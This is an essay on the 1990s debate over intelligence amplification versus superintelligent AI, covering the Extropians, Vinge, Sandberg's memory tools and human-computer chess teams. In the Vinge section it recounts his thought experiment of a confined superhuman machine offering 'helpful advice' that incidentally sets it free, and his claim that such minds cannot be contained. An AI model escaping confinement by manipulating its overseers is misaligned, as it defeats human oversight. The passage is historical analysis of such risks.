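# Intelligence amplification as an alternative to superintelligent AI: the 1990s debate over drugs, neurosurgery and tools

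## What was intelligence amplification, and who argued about it in the 1990s?

Intelligence amplification (IA) means raising what a human mind can do with tools, drugs, surgery, implants or genetic changes. Artificial intelligence (AI) means building a separate machine mind to do the thinking. A shopkeeper who tries out next year's prices in a spreadsheet uses a mild form of IA. The spreadsheet lets the shopkeeper do far more arithmetic than anyone could with a pencil, but the shopkeeper still decides what to ask and how to interpret the answer. A spam filter is an everyday example of AI because it sorts the mail on its own, and its owner never looks at most of the results.

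In *Intelligence Amplification*, the engineers' association IEEE similarly treats the human as the thinking agent and the machine as a tool, but limits the term to information technology. In the 1990s, transhumanists, who want to use science and technology to take people beyond their present biological limits, used the term more broadly to include memory drugs and brain implants.

The people who argued about intelligence amplification in the 1990s cared about it because of superintelligence, meaning a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in a 1993 essay that such minds would bring on a "singularity", the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and old models of the future fail. He thought amplified humans, as well as machines, might bring it about. The Extropians, a transhumanist movement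 based in California, spent much of the decade arguing about this on their e-mail list.

Much of that argument depended on what counts as being more intelligent. Native intelligence is a person's mental ability without any amplifier. Effective intelligence is what the person can accomplish with their tools. The Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg contrasted it with "personal" intelligence in 1997. The spreadsheet raises the shopkeeper's effective intelligence but doesn't change their native intelligence.

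### Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart

The term goes back to W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who worked on the theory of self-regulating machines. Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, compared thinking with muscle power. The Romans could have tried to breed stronger slaves, but the real advance came when people tapped sources of power outside their own bodies. A workman in Ashby's day had a thousand horsepower at his disposal and about a tenth of one horsepower in his muscles. Apply the same ratio of ten thousand to one to an ordinary IQ of 100 and the result is an IQ of a million. (This is a figure of speech more than an estimate, since IQ scores rank people against each other and nobody can multiply them like horsepower.)

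Ashby proposed to amplify intelligence by treating it as selection. Random processes will eventually produce every possible answer, so the hard part is picking the right one, and a person can delegate the picking. Suppose a man needs a plumber and knows two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a choice between two options, or one bit of selection. His secretary then looks up Green's number in a directory of 50,000, which is 15.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 50,000), so the man's small selection has led to a much larger one. Ashby wanted a machine to take the secretary's place. People would specify a result, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed, and the machine would reject one arrangement of the economy after another until it reached one that met the conditions. By the definitions above, this is closer to AI than to IA, even though Ashby's proposal is part of the history of the term IA.

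In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and make the final judgments, while computers did the routine work in between. He had logged his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went to preparation, such as looking things up, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. He admitted that one person was an inadequate sample. He also expected the partnership to be temporary, because he thought machines would probably outdo the brain eventually. He cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines to do much militarily useful thinking alone before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though Licklider allowed that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

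Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, turned the idea into a research programme. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) proposed improving a whole system made up of a trained person, artifacts (physical aids, from pencils to computers), language (the concepts and symbols a person thinks with) and methodology (procedures for solving problems). He thought that a change in one part would change the others. He tried writing with a pencil fastened to a brick, and found that the writing was slower and less precise, and got bigger when the writer hurried. He then asked how record keeping, government and careful written argument would have developed if people had never had a handier tool. He argued that a computer with a display screen would bring the same kind of change in the opposite direction, by making such work easier. He planned to give one to programmers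 early on, then use each gain in effectiveness to help achieve the next.

Engelbart at first rejected Ashby's term because he didn't think he was making anyone more intelligent. He later accepted it to mean that a person and their aids together show more intelligence than the person could alone, with the proviso that the term "does not imply any attempt to increase native human intelligence".

So none of the three proposed altering the brain. That idea has separate origins, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom traces to British scientists of the 1920s in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). He recounts that the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane predicted in 1923 that genetics would make people smarter, and that J. D. Bernal speculated about bionic implants in 1929. By the 1990s, people on the same mailing list were discussing both approaches, with and without changes to the brain.

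### The Extropians

Max More, a philosopher from Bristol who had moved to California, and Tom Morrow (a pen name of the legal scholar Tom Bell) published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. The title plays on entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. The two then founded the Extropy Institute, in 1992 according to Bostrom and in 1990 according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*. The mailing list opened in 1991. The Institute's record, *Extro Conferences*, lists the first conference in 1994 and others in 1995, 1997, 1999 and 2001.

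The movement was small. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in his critical essay *The Extropian Creed*, put the magazine's readership at several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997. A 1995 cover story in The Observer described the members as a loose association of computer programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians, mostly American. Bostrom, who was active in the wider movement, thinks the list probably mattered more than the conferences.

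A few of the regulars did much of the arguing about amplification. Sandberg, then a neuroscience student, collected material on nearly every method. Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, was interested in how quickly amplification could progress. Hal Finney was a programmer who had written about electronic cash for *Extropy*, and Dan Clemmensen often wrote about computers and the singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky was 17 when he joined in. In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced two web pages to the list, one of them on "Algernon's Law", his rule that any simple major enhancement of human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage. (Algernon is the laboratory mouse in a science fiction story about surgically raised intelligence.) The following May, he defended the rule against a member who thought it too new to call a law, in the message *Nootropics and Algernon's Law*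 (1997).

Yudkowsky also questioned whether the movement cared about intelligence at all. In January 1997 he described Extropians as "more rocket scientists than cognitive scientists", people who wanted to take over the universe and improve their bodies but only "occasionally" wanted better minds. More (1997) replied the next day in *Algernon's Law vs. Einstein's Experience*, calling this far off base. He wrote that the printed definition of extropy included boosting intelligence, and that practically every Extropian he had known was interested in a better mind, often intensely. He cited the movement's interest in smart drugs, creativity, rational thinking, neural-computer integration and uploading (copying a mind into a computer).

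More ran the Institute and was not a neutral witness, but the documents support him on the declared aim. The first principle in *The Extropian Principles* (More 1998) opens with the search for "more intelligence, wisdom, and effectiveness". His 2001 glossary includes a definition of "Extropian", dated 1988, that mentions becoming more intelligent. The conference programmes fit Yudkowsky's complaint better. No talk title in 1994 or 1995 mentioned raising human intelligence, and in 1997 one of the ten did, Sandberg's "Amplifying Cognition". Ageing got far more room. Titles are a crude measure, but it seems that everyone in the movement endorsed higher intelligence and fewer people worked on how to achieve it.

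Members of the list also disagreed about where higher intelligence would lead. One who signed as The Low Willow (1997) replied to the same message that he had come to these ideas through Vinge's fiction and, like others, had grown more conservative since. He wrote that he and others were attacking the singularity itself, especially in its strongest form.

### The means and the sequence of events

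Sandberg kept a web page called *Intelligence Amplification*, and its surviving version, from March 2000, gives a good idea of the range. He listed drugs, bionic enhancements, uploading, ways of managing information, and old methods such as mnemonics and training. Leaving out uploading, which would replace the brain altogether, most of what people argued about belongs to three families:

- Tools, which leave the brain alone and change what a person works with. Sandberg's examples run from mind maps to search software that serves as an extra memory. Mnemonics and study techniques fit here too, in Engelbart's broad sense of a tool.
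- Drugs, above all nootropics, which people take to improve memory or thinking and which the press of the time often called "smart drugs".
- Surgery or implants, which change the brain's structure or connect it to a machine. Hardly anyone could try these, so the discussion was mostly theoretical.

People outside the movement drew up similar lists. Cosma Shalizi's online notebook *Intelligence augmentation* (1994) lists Ashby-style machines, early education, drugs (which "don't seem to work (yet)") and genetic tampering. Genetic methods gained prominence among the Extropians late in the decade, when the 1999 conference discussed whether genetic engineering should only prevent disease or also improve healthy people.

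| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1990–1992 | More and Bell found the Extropy Institute; the mailing list opens in 1991 |
| 1993 | Vinge publishes his essay on the singularity |
| 1994 | First Extro conference, with the roboticist Hans Moravec as keynote speaker |
| 1995 | Second Extro conference, with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as keynote speaker |
| November 1996 | Yudkowsky announces "Algernon's Law" to the list |
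| January 1997 | The list argues over Algernon's Law and "intelligence increase"; More answers Yudkowsky |
| May 1997 | Members dispute whether Algernon's Law rules out nootropics without side effects |
| August 1997 | Third Extro conference: Sandberg speaks on extending memory and intelligence, and a panel debates the onset of AI |
| Early 1998 | Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association, partly to give the movement more academic respectability |
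| September 1998 | The list spends two weeks on Vinge's singularity |
| August 1999 | Fourth Extro conference, on life extension and genetic engineering |
| March 2000 | Sandberg updates his page on intelligence amplification |

In 1998, list members debated whether amplification, once it began to work, would run away within days or weeks in the hands of a few people (a "spike") or spread to many people over years (a "swell").

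### What survives

Most of the record is e-mail, and there are few formal papers. The list's archives are still online, as are the Institute's leaflets and some personal pages, such as Sandberg's. Reboil's wiki entry *Extropy* links to an archive of the magazine's 17 issues, printed between 1988 and 1996. Hanson saved a selection from a much longer exchange as *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). The early institutional history was already hard to find in 1999, when Yudkowsky had to ask the list, in *History of ExI and Foresight?* (1999), who had founded the Institute, how large the first group was and who had paid for it.

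It's hard to know how well these messages represent the movement. Several thousand people may have read the magazine, but the archives preserve only those who liked to write, and an argument that one person repeated every week can look in retrospect like a widely held view. The list also attracted people who enjoyed the discussion but were not, in Bostrom's word, joiners. He calls the quality of the postings varied, "putting it mildly", though he thinks the best of them were well ahead of anything in print. The archives are good evidence of which arguments people had thought of by a given date, but not of how many Extropians believed them.

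### Amplification and AI together

Few of the participants treated amplification and AI as strict rivals. The Institute's leaflet of March 1997, *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997), included both augmenting intelligence and developing artificial intelligence in its list of goals. More's *Principles* of the following year named "intelligence intensifiers", neural-computer integration and AI among the technologies that would transform human life, and he expected people eventually to integrate their intelligent technology into themselves. The keynote speakers at the first two conferences were Moravec and Minsky, who built robots and AI professionally. Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have minded much how the singularity was reached. His announcement of November 1996 paired a practical guide to enhancing human intelligence with an essay urging readers to reach the singularity as fast as possible.

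A later version, *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003), drops AI from the corresponding list of technologies. This is weak evidence that More had changed his mind about AI, because the list also drops neural-computer integration and off-planet migration, and he had not turned against those.

People disagreed about whether amplified humans or thinking machines would come first, whether the change would be sudden, and what anyone could usefully do about it at the time. Someone who prefers amplification instead of AI needs a reason to fear AI. The modern reason is alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. Vinge had raised the safety question in 1993, but it did not get its own panel at the Extro conferences until 2001. Yudkowsky and Sandberg were among the speakers on that panel, "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence".

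## Why did Vernor Vinge expect amplification to be easier than AI, and did he think it safer?

Vinge wrote stories about amplification long before he argued for it. The hero of "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is a chimpanzee whom experimenters have raised to human intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a March 1993 symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He turned to amplification fairly late in the paper, after arguing that nobody could prevent superhuman intelligence or keep it under control, because he wanted a less dangerous way to reach it.

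### Why he thought nobody could stop it

Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might come about:

- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a superhuman entity.
- The interface between a person and a computer becomes so close that the person reasonably counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

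In 1993 Vinge used the term "intelligence amplification" mainly for work on networks and interfaces. By 2005 he also included biological enhancement.

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady growth of computer power, though experts disagreed widely about how much power a brain has. At a workshop in August 1992, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Most accepted Hans Moravec's estimate that parity was 10 to 40 years away, and another minority suspected that the brain might be as much as ten billion times more powerful than the computers. If computer power doubles every 18 months, a thousandfold gap closes in 15 years and a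 ten-billionfold gap in about 50, well after 2030. Vinge accepted that if the pessimists were right there might never be a singularity, because hardware progress would level off once engineers could no longer automate the design work.

Vinge's forecast gives a date for whichever of his four routes succeeds first. It doesn't favour AI over amplification, because three of the routes depend directly on better computers.

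He also thought that if the singularity could happen, it would. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so people would keep making advances even if every government in the world were terrified of the result. A law against them would only ensure that somebody else made them first. Vinge offered little evidence for this argument about incentives. The only ban he mentioned was from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, and he did not consider whether governments could agree to hold back and check on each other.

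Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, thought people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them, physically or with rules, and examining their results. Vinge replied with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house with limited data access to the outside, and your masters think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. Ten years for you would be about five minutes for them. They could refuse all advice, but then they would get little use out of you.

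Vinge called a mind that is like a human one but faster "weakly superhuman", and he expected "strong superhumanity" to differ from human thought much more deeply. A dog that thought at very high speed for a thousand years would probably not arrive at any human insight.

Vinge objected to built-in rules, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots, because of competition. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so people would end up building the more dangerous kind. Rules could still work if they reduced performance only slightly, or if nobody was competing. Vinge didn't estimate how much performance the rules would take away, and his claim seems to me mere opinion.

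Vinge thought the singularity could turn out "pretty bad", with human extinction as one possibility. But he compared it to an avalanche, which something small can set off, and argued that people could still choose the initial conditions. Amplification was his main candidate for making those conditions better.

### The case for starting with people

Vinge wrote that amplification was very likely a much easier way to reach superhumanity than "pure AI", because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". Someone who starts with a person can work on improvements without first having to figure out what people really are and then build a machine that is all of that, as someone building a mind from nothing must.

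Vinge believed that intelligence amplification was already happening, mostly without its developers noticing. In his view, people in some sense exceed their natural intelligence whenever they get better ways to find or share information. He guessed that a PhD and a good workstation could together get top marks on any written intelligence test then in existence. He also cited two biological precedents, which he called conjectural. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals, and the biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that partnership between organisms is a great force in evolution. Vinge did not propose cutting AI research, and he expected AI and amplification research to help each other.

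Computer science departments could have started most of Vinge's proposed projects immediately. He wanted programs that let human intuition guide searches normally left to machines. He also suggested joint human-computer art, chess tournaments open to human-computer teams, interfaces that don't tie people to a desk, and decision aids that take guidance from the user as well as giving answers. He wanted designers of groupware (software for teams) to treat the group as a combined organism, with rules of order that keep each member's expertise separate from their ego.

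He thought the Internet was progressing fastest of all and might bring on the singularity before anything else. He believed computer systems would already have broken down under their own complexity if administrators had not helped each other on Usenet, the discussion network. His more distant proposals were prosthetic limbs that connect nerves to silicon, direct links into the brain, and experiments to give animal embryos access to simulated neural structures while their brains formed.

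### Is a working brain a head start?

For tools, Vinge's premise looks sound, since nobody has to understand or alter the brain to use them. But tools don't improve the human part of the team. Vinge (2010) made a similar point about networks in a talk to AI researchers, listed as "Species of Mind" in his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. However good the networks get, the human side is limited to a few billion people, while the machines have much more room to grow.

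The brain's working design is a head start only if someone can modify it. Lemire (2015) writes that it can be orders of magnitude easier to reprogram something from scratch than to start from tangled code that somehow works. The brain poses a similar problem, because evolution produced it by piling changes on changes and there is no documentation. Vinge met this difficulty in his own proposals. He thought that merely inserting a grid of high-bandwidth receivers into a brain would certainly not add to its existing pathways, and that the grid might have to be present while the embryo's brain was developing. If so, the first people with such an interface would need about twenty years to grow up, more than half of the time between his essay and 2030.

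Brains aren't necessarily easy to improve just because people differ a good deal in intelligence while sharing much the same brain design. The research group AI Impacts explains why in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*. The differences between an ordinary brain and a brilliant one may be small, but harmful mutations may account for much of the variation, in which case the brilliant person mostly has fewer faults. Repairing faults might bring many people up to the level of the best existing minds, which would matter a great deal, but it wouldn't show anyone how to go beyond that level.

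Vinge's comparison also depends on how hard AI is. He assumed that its builders would have to figure out what people are before they could build anything equivalent. Lemire disputes this by comparing AI to flight, arguing that the Wright brothers could not have modelled how a bird flies and that a Boeing does not look like a bird. One speaker in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* suggests that the key variables for AI are the size of the neural network and the length of its training. Developers now build the leading systems largely by training big networks on huge amounts of data, and they often can't explain how the result works. This part of Vinge's argument has held up poorly, because AI did not require the understanding that he thought would make it slow.

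Vinge came close to seeing this himself. In 1998, replying to critics' comments on the singularity that Robin Hanson had collected, he named software complexity as the most likely barrier to AI. He proposed a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", by which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then improve software by the same fixed amount, so a thousandfold increase would add only about ten such improvements. He also suggested a test. If programmers went on designing software deterministically, he would bet that the barrier was real. If they began to get results from non-deterministic, biological approaches on very powerful hardware, the singularity was probably on its way. Trained neural networks fit that second description pretty well.

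Vinge returned to the problem in his 2003 notes to the 1993 essay, included in Vinge (2013), *Technological Singularity*. He called the failure to organise powerful hardware into a superhuman mind the strongest argument against the singularity, and said that the "teaching" or "embryonic development" of machines might make such a mind possible.

A software barrier would have hurt amplification too, since most of Vinge's proposed tools were software, but probably less, because a person in the loop can make up for some of the software's errors. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he observed that human air traffic controllers sometimes put two planes on a collision course, but that one software error, with no people involved, might send twelve planes to a single spot. If AI had stalled, amplification might well have been easier.

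### "A rather sinister elite"

Vinge had hoped that discussing amplification would turn up some clearly safer approaches, since amplification would let people take part in the change. Looking back over his proposals, he was sure only that people should consider them and that they might provide more options, and he found some of them a little scary.

One of Vinge's informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". (In the version that the *Whole Earth Review* printed that winter, *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge left out the reviewer and gave the worry as his own.) A few people would have far more power than everyone else, and they would still carry the millions of years of "evolutionary baggage" that makes humans treat competition as deadly. Vinge thought much of this deadliness was unnecessary in the modern world, where losers copy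 the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. He wrote that a creature built from scratch "might possibly be a much more benign entity".

Vinge's suggestion that a machine might be more benign than an amplified human is surprising, because the same essay had just explained why nobody could confine a superhuman machine or give it effective rules. He hedged the suggestion heavily, and he was right to. A mind without evolved aggression would also lack evolved sympathy, unless its makers managed to put some in. By Vinge's own account those makers would be competing, which would make it harder for them to take care over a machine's character. His comparison does count against the idea that amplified people are safe simply because they are people, but it gives much less reason to think that machines would be safer.

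Spreading amplification to everyone didn't fully reassure him either. He noted that even an Internet that woke up together with all of humanity could look like a nightmare, as in Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers*. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at very high bandwidth and to copy and merge parts of themselves, so even the most benign outcome would upset people's ideas of what a self is.

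### What he said later

Three years after the NASA paper, Vinge was more hopeful about competition. In *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?* (1996), which he wrote for a science fiction convention, he pointed out that bacteria compete but also exchange genes so freely that the losers often contribute to later solutions. Similarly, when a company fails, its staff usually survive and take their knowledge elsewhere. Vinge suggested that superhuman minds on a network might compete in this way, with losers continuing to take part. But this depends on weak boundaries between selves, and he admitted that humans have very strong ones. The idea would therefore fit an elite of separately amplified people least well.

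From the late 1990s he put more weight on the speed of the transition. In his 1998 replies he hoped for a slow transition, which he called "ever so much safer", but expected a very fast one. His worst case was an arms race between two states, both convinced that the first to achieve superintelligence would win for good and both taking bigger chances as the final hours approached. He thought that might be an extinction event. In the 2003 notes he distinguished a "hard takeoff", a transition to superhuman control in a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff" lasting decades or perhaps more than a century. Only a soft takeoff would give people much time to plan and experiment.

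This gave him a new argument for amplification. In a talk at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) presented amplification as a way to try for a soft takeoff. Thousands of researchers were already working on it, many of whom never thought about the singularity. It might let researchers keep up as events approached the runaway, and together with the Internet it could bring a great many thoughtful people into the discussion. He conceded that this might not slow anything down, but thought it would allow some consideration and control along the way. That is a more modest claim than saying amplified people would be good.

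He also kept the old objection, which he now credited to his friend Mike Gannis. In Vinge's paraphrase, people carry "millions of years of bloody baggage", machines could be much less destructive, and if humans are going to turn themselves into gods, Gannis would trust only himself to go first. Vinge accepted all of this except the last part, and said that any analysis of amplification should take the danger into account. To reduce it, he suggested that governments and others strongly encourage public research, since nobody could ban secret military research, and that as many people as possible benefit from the results. He already considered humanity as a whole a greater-than-human source of wisdom.

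Both remedies address the danger of an elite better than the danger of human instincts. Wide access stops a few people from getting far ahead, but it gives more power to a great many people with the same instincts. Vinge relied on most of them meaning well. In a 2008 interview, which David Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024) after Vinge's death, he said that almost all of the hundreds of millions of people then online were "persons of goodwill", and that together they had more wisdom than any elite. He had also become less worried about the elite. He told Orban that people who grew smarter along with their machines would probably be more benign than most elite factions of the past, though he still found the prospect of their moving away from everyone else unsettling.

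In the 2010 talk Vinge kept his forecast window of 2005 to 2030 but was less enthusiastic about amplification. He said that many singularity enthusiasts found it "a safe and comforting path", because someone who keeps getting smarter might follow the change as easily as people followed past technological revolutions. He didn't think extreme amplification would be especially safe if it came abruptly, since humans are "naturally bloody-minded", although it could come gradually. He also doubted that amplification would last, saying that biological life "doesn't have legs" in this context. The claim that amplification is easier than AI does not reappear in his notes for the talk, and he told the AI researchers in the audience that he expected them to achieve everything AI optimists had ever hoped for.

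Vinge still saw some use for enhanced humans, who would be among the first superhuman minds and might be able to keep up with the early events and perhaps influence them. He thought even superhuman machines should be glad to have ordinary humans around, because disasters can happen to anybody and humans are "the all-purpose backup".

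## Can tools make a person effectively more intelligent?

Vinge counted every better way to find or share information as a small gain in intelligence. Anders Sandberg made a related argument on the Extropians' list on 21 January 1997, replying to James Rogers, who had written that vast improvements in intelligence would be the defining feature of human progress. Sandberg wasn't sure that brain power was the important point. He wrote that his computer already let him consult experts across the world, solve mathematical problems quickly and reliably, gather information much faster than in a library and keep his results for years. This had raised his productivity, which he called his "effective intelligence".

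Sandberg attributed the gain to "black boxes", more or less autonomous systems that do complex work for people who don't need to understand how. Someone who asks a mathematics program for an integral gets the answer without knowing the method. He compared this to learning a skill such as typing, where a beginner has to think about every letter but a practised typist experiences a very complex process as a single act. He thought the modern environment was full of such simplifications, which make people more efficient without making them more intelligent. Greater *personal* intelligence might therefore matter less in the future than greater *effective* intelligence. He also wrote that many technologies seem to decrease intelligence, but gave no examples.

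The comparison with typing works well for attention, since a learned skill and a black box both free the mind for something else, but less well for understanding. The typist once learned every step and can usually tell when a finger has slipped, while someone using the mathematics program may never have known the method and may not notice a wrong answer. Another member, Guru George (1997), objected that people still need native intelligence to learn such tools and use them well.

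Equating effective intelligence with productivity is also a problem, because productivity includes help from other people. By this measure, a company director with 500 able employees has enormous effective intelligence, even if the director is not especially intelligent. The measure captures how much a person gets done with their helpers, but not how much of it depends on the person. In 1997 this hardly mattered for computers, because most programs could do very little without a user.

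### The talk at Extro 3

Sandberg gave a fuller version of his case at Extro 3, the Extropy Institute's third conference. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Amplifying Cognition* (2015), a web notice of the talk, dates the conference to 9 and 10 August 1997 in San Jose. Sandberg, in *Amplifying Cognition*, kept to methods that people already had or could expect soon. He talked mostly about memory, because he thought its limits also limit intelligence. People can hold only about seven items in mind at once, which puts a ceiling on how complex their thinking can get, and long-term memory is selective enough to bias their judgment. He sorted the remedies by whether they are inside or outside the person, and by whether they are more like hardware or software:

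| | Software | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Mnemonics, study skills | Nootropics, care of the brain's health, bionic implants |
| External | Databases, software agents, user interfaces | Paper, computers, wearable computers |

He didn't take the grid too seriously, since nobody can separate hardware from software cleanly inside a brain.

Internal software, such as mnemonics, is the oldest kind of tool. Medieval students learned the layout of a building room by room, then "stored" a book in it by linking each passage to the objects and people in a room. They recalled the book by imagining themselves walking through the building. Sandberg reported that mnemonics can improve memory for certain kinds of data by a factor of ten or a hundred, but provide no understanding of the data. He considered paper the most powerful amplifier so far, even though it can only store information, not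 process it. He was more cautious about nootropics.

Sasha Chislenko, another speaker at the conference, went further than Sandberg. According to *EXTRO-3*, an attendee's report to the list (Reynolds, 1997), Chislenko argued that people had already become "fyborgs", with most of their functions located outside their biological bodies. If that's right, the boundary between a person's own abilities and those of their tools is partly a matter of convention.

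### The Remembrance Agent

Sandberg's best example was a program he used himself, the Remembrance Agent from the MIT Media Lab. Rhodes and Starner (1996), in *Remembrance Agent*, wanted to help people who don't remember enough to ask a question. A search program can find the deadline for a conference, but it is no use to someone who has forgotten that the conference exists. Their program ran all the time inside a text editor:

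1. Every night it indexed the user's old e-mail, notes and other documents.
2. As the user typed or read, it took the latest stretch of text, which could be the last 10, 50 or 500 words.
3. It compared that text with the indexed documents by the frequency of the words they had in common.
4. It listed the best matches at the bottom of the window, one line each, and changed the list only every ten seconds or so to avoid distracting the user.
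5. The user could ignore the list or open a document with a short key combination.

The program could not interpret the meaning of the documents, but the choice of files made its results somewhat personal. The word "agents" would bring up documents about software in an AI researcher's archive and about solvents in a chemist's. Sandberg's copy searched his mail, web pages and bibliographic files. He called it an extended associative memory, and thought that with a big medical database it could suggest references to people as they wrote scientific articles.

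Rhodes and Maes (2000) later ran a controlled test. They asked 27 people at MIT to write a newspaper-style article about student housing, and gave everyone a search page for an archive of 16,240 articles from the student paper. About half also got the Remembrance Agent and a similar program that annotated web pages. After dropping two outliers from the control group, Rhodes and Maes found that people with the extra programs looked at 7.3 articles on average, against 2.8 for the control group. More than three-quarters of the people with all three tools ranked the Remembrance Agent as the best, and one called it "almost an unfair advantage".

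Rhodes and Maes also scored the finished articles for facts, references to the newspaper and overall quality, without knowing who had used which tools, and found no significant difference between the groups. With only 25 people, and a lot of variation between them, the test could easily have missed a modest improvement. The tool clearly changed how much people read, but the experiment did not show that it improved what they wrote. This matters for Sandberg's claim because his evidence was his own experience of getting more done, and the people in the experiment also felt that they had an advantage.

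In a second test, nine researchers rated citations that the system had suggested for their own papers. They gave the citations 3.4 out of 5 for relevance to the section concerned but 2.7 for usefulness. They already knew all the citations they found relevant but useless, and in 68% of those cases the rater had written the cited work.

### Wearables, implants and a single system

Sandberg expected tools like this to move from the desk into clothing. A computer worn all day and its user could adapt to each other and become "more and more a composite being". He saw wearables as a way to test interfaces for later brain implants, and perhaps as a serious competitor to the implants, because people could avoid dangerous neurosurgery and long training if they could "just buy a good wearable".

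A wearable version of the Remembrance Agent already existed at MIT. Rhodes and Maes describe a computer that fitted in a shoulder bag, with a head-mounted display and a one-handed keyboard on which people averaged about 35 words a minute. It used the wearer's location, the time and the people in the room to choose which old notes to show. Wearers could take notes while keeping eye contact with a speaker, but found it hard to read the display and talk at the same time, so they mostly looked things up during pauses. A faster computer would not fix this, because the user has limited attention. An implant would presumably have the same problem if its user had to read or listen to what it delivered.

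Sandberg was right that many people would want an external computer with them all day, although most ended up carrying a phone instead of wearing a display. In the talk, he also wished he could copy text from a printed page with a small camera and paste it into a program, which phones can now do.

He thought the main weakness of existing tools was that they didn't work together. People used a mathematics program, a database and a mnemonic separately, and most programs could barely exchange data. He suggested that better hardware tends to increase existing abilities, while better software can add new kinds, and that a good combination of the two could be very powerful. He wanted a unified system whose tools would amplify "not only the human user but also each other". He didn't discuss what would be left for the user to do if the tools became very good at amplifying each other.

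### Human-computer teams in chess

Chess offers a clearer test than office work, because games have winners and the computer can also play alone. Vinge had imagined computer-assisted chess tournaments in his novel *The Peace War* (1984), and in 1993 he proposed real ones. He pointed out that programs could already beat almost everyone, and asked how much work had gone into finding out what a human could do with a program's help. He hoped that admitting human-computer teams to tournaments would help research on amplification as much as admitting computers had helped research on AI.

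Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in May 1997. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls wondering what would happen if humans and machines played as partners to produce the highest level of chess ever. He called this Advanced Chess. In its first match, in León, Spain, in June 1998, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov each had an hour per game and could check their ideas with the same chess program, Fritz 5. They drew 3–3.

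Freestyle chess, which followed, allowed any kind of help, including several people and several computers on one side. Players called these teams centaurs. Eight large freestyle tournaments took place online between 2005 and 2008. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won the first with three computers, ahead of grandmasters with better machines. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good method could beat a strong computer alone, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse method.

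One tournament is weak evidence for a rule like that, and an entry running the chess supercomputer Hydra won the next event. Part of the rule has better support. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players' results in ordinary, centaur and engine-only tournaments (an engine is a program that chooses chess moves). It found that skill at working with engines was unrelated to ordinary chess skill, or even negatively related to it. This supports Sandberg's distinction, since the players with the most personal ability at chess were not reliably those with the most effective ability.

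It's less clear how much the humans added, even at the height of freestyle. Kenneth Regan, who studies computer chess, used the engine Stockfish 4 to compare 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 with almost the same number by computers alone. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he reports that the freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often they matched Stockfish's moves. When he ranked them by the average size of their errors, the teams did slightly worse than the computers, mainly because of one series of engine matches played at longer time limits than the freestyle events.

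Whatever advantage there was soon faded. The mathematician Timothy Chow noted that the 2005 tournament came two years before a much stronger engine, Rybka, won the world computer championship. He wrote in *AI in Chess/Kasparov* (2010) that the amount a human could contribute "keeps shrinking". The economist Tyler Cowen had used freestyle chess in a book as an example of people and machines doing better together. In November 2013, he suggested in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* that the turning point might be close.

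There was no single turning point, because it depended on the clock. A passage of Cowen's post that the blog entry *Rise of the Machines....Again* (2013) quotes gives the state of play at several speeds:

- In games of 30 to 60 seconds, humans had added nothing for some time.
- At 90 minutes a game, the best teams were stronger than the best programs in about 2008, but perhaps no longer by 2013 or 2014.
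- At a day per move, humans still helped, according to some of the people Cowen cited.

This makes sense given what the humans were doing. According to Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big...*, they ruled out whole sets of moves so that the computer didn't waste time on them, and they compared the advice of different programs. Both jobs take a person several minutes, and the first is less useful when the computer has time to spare.

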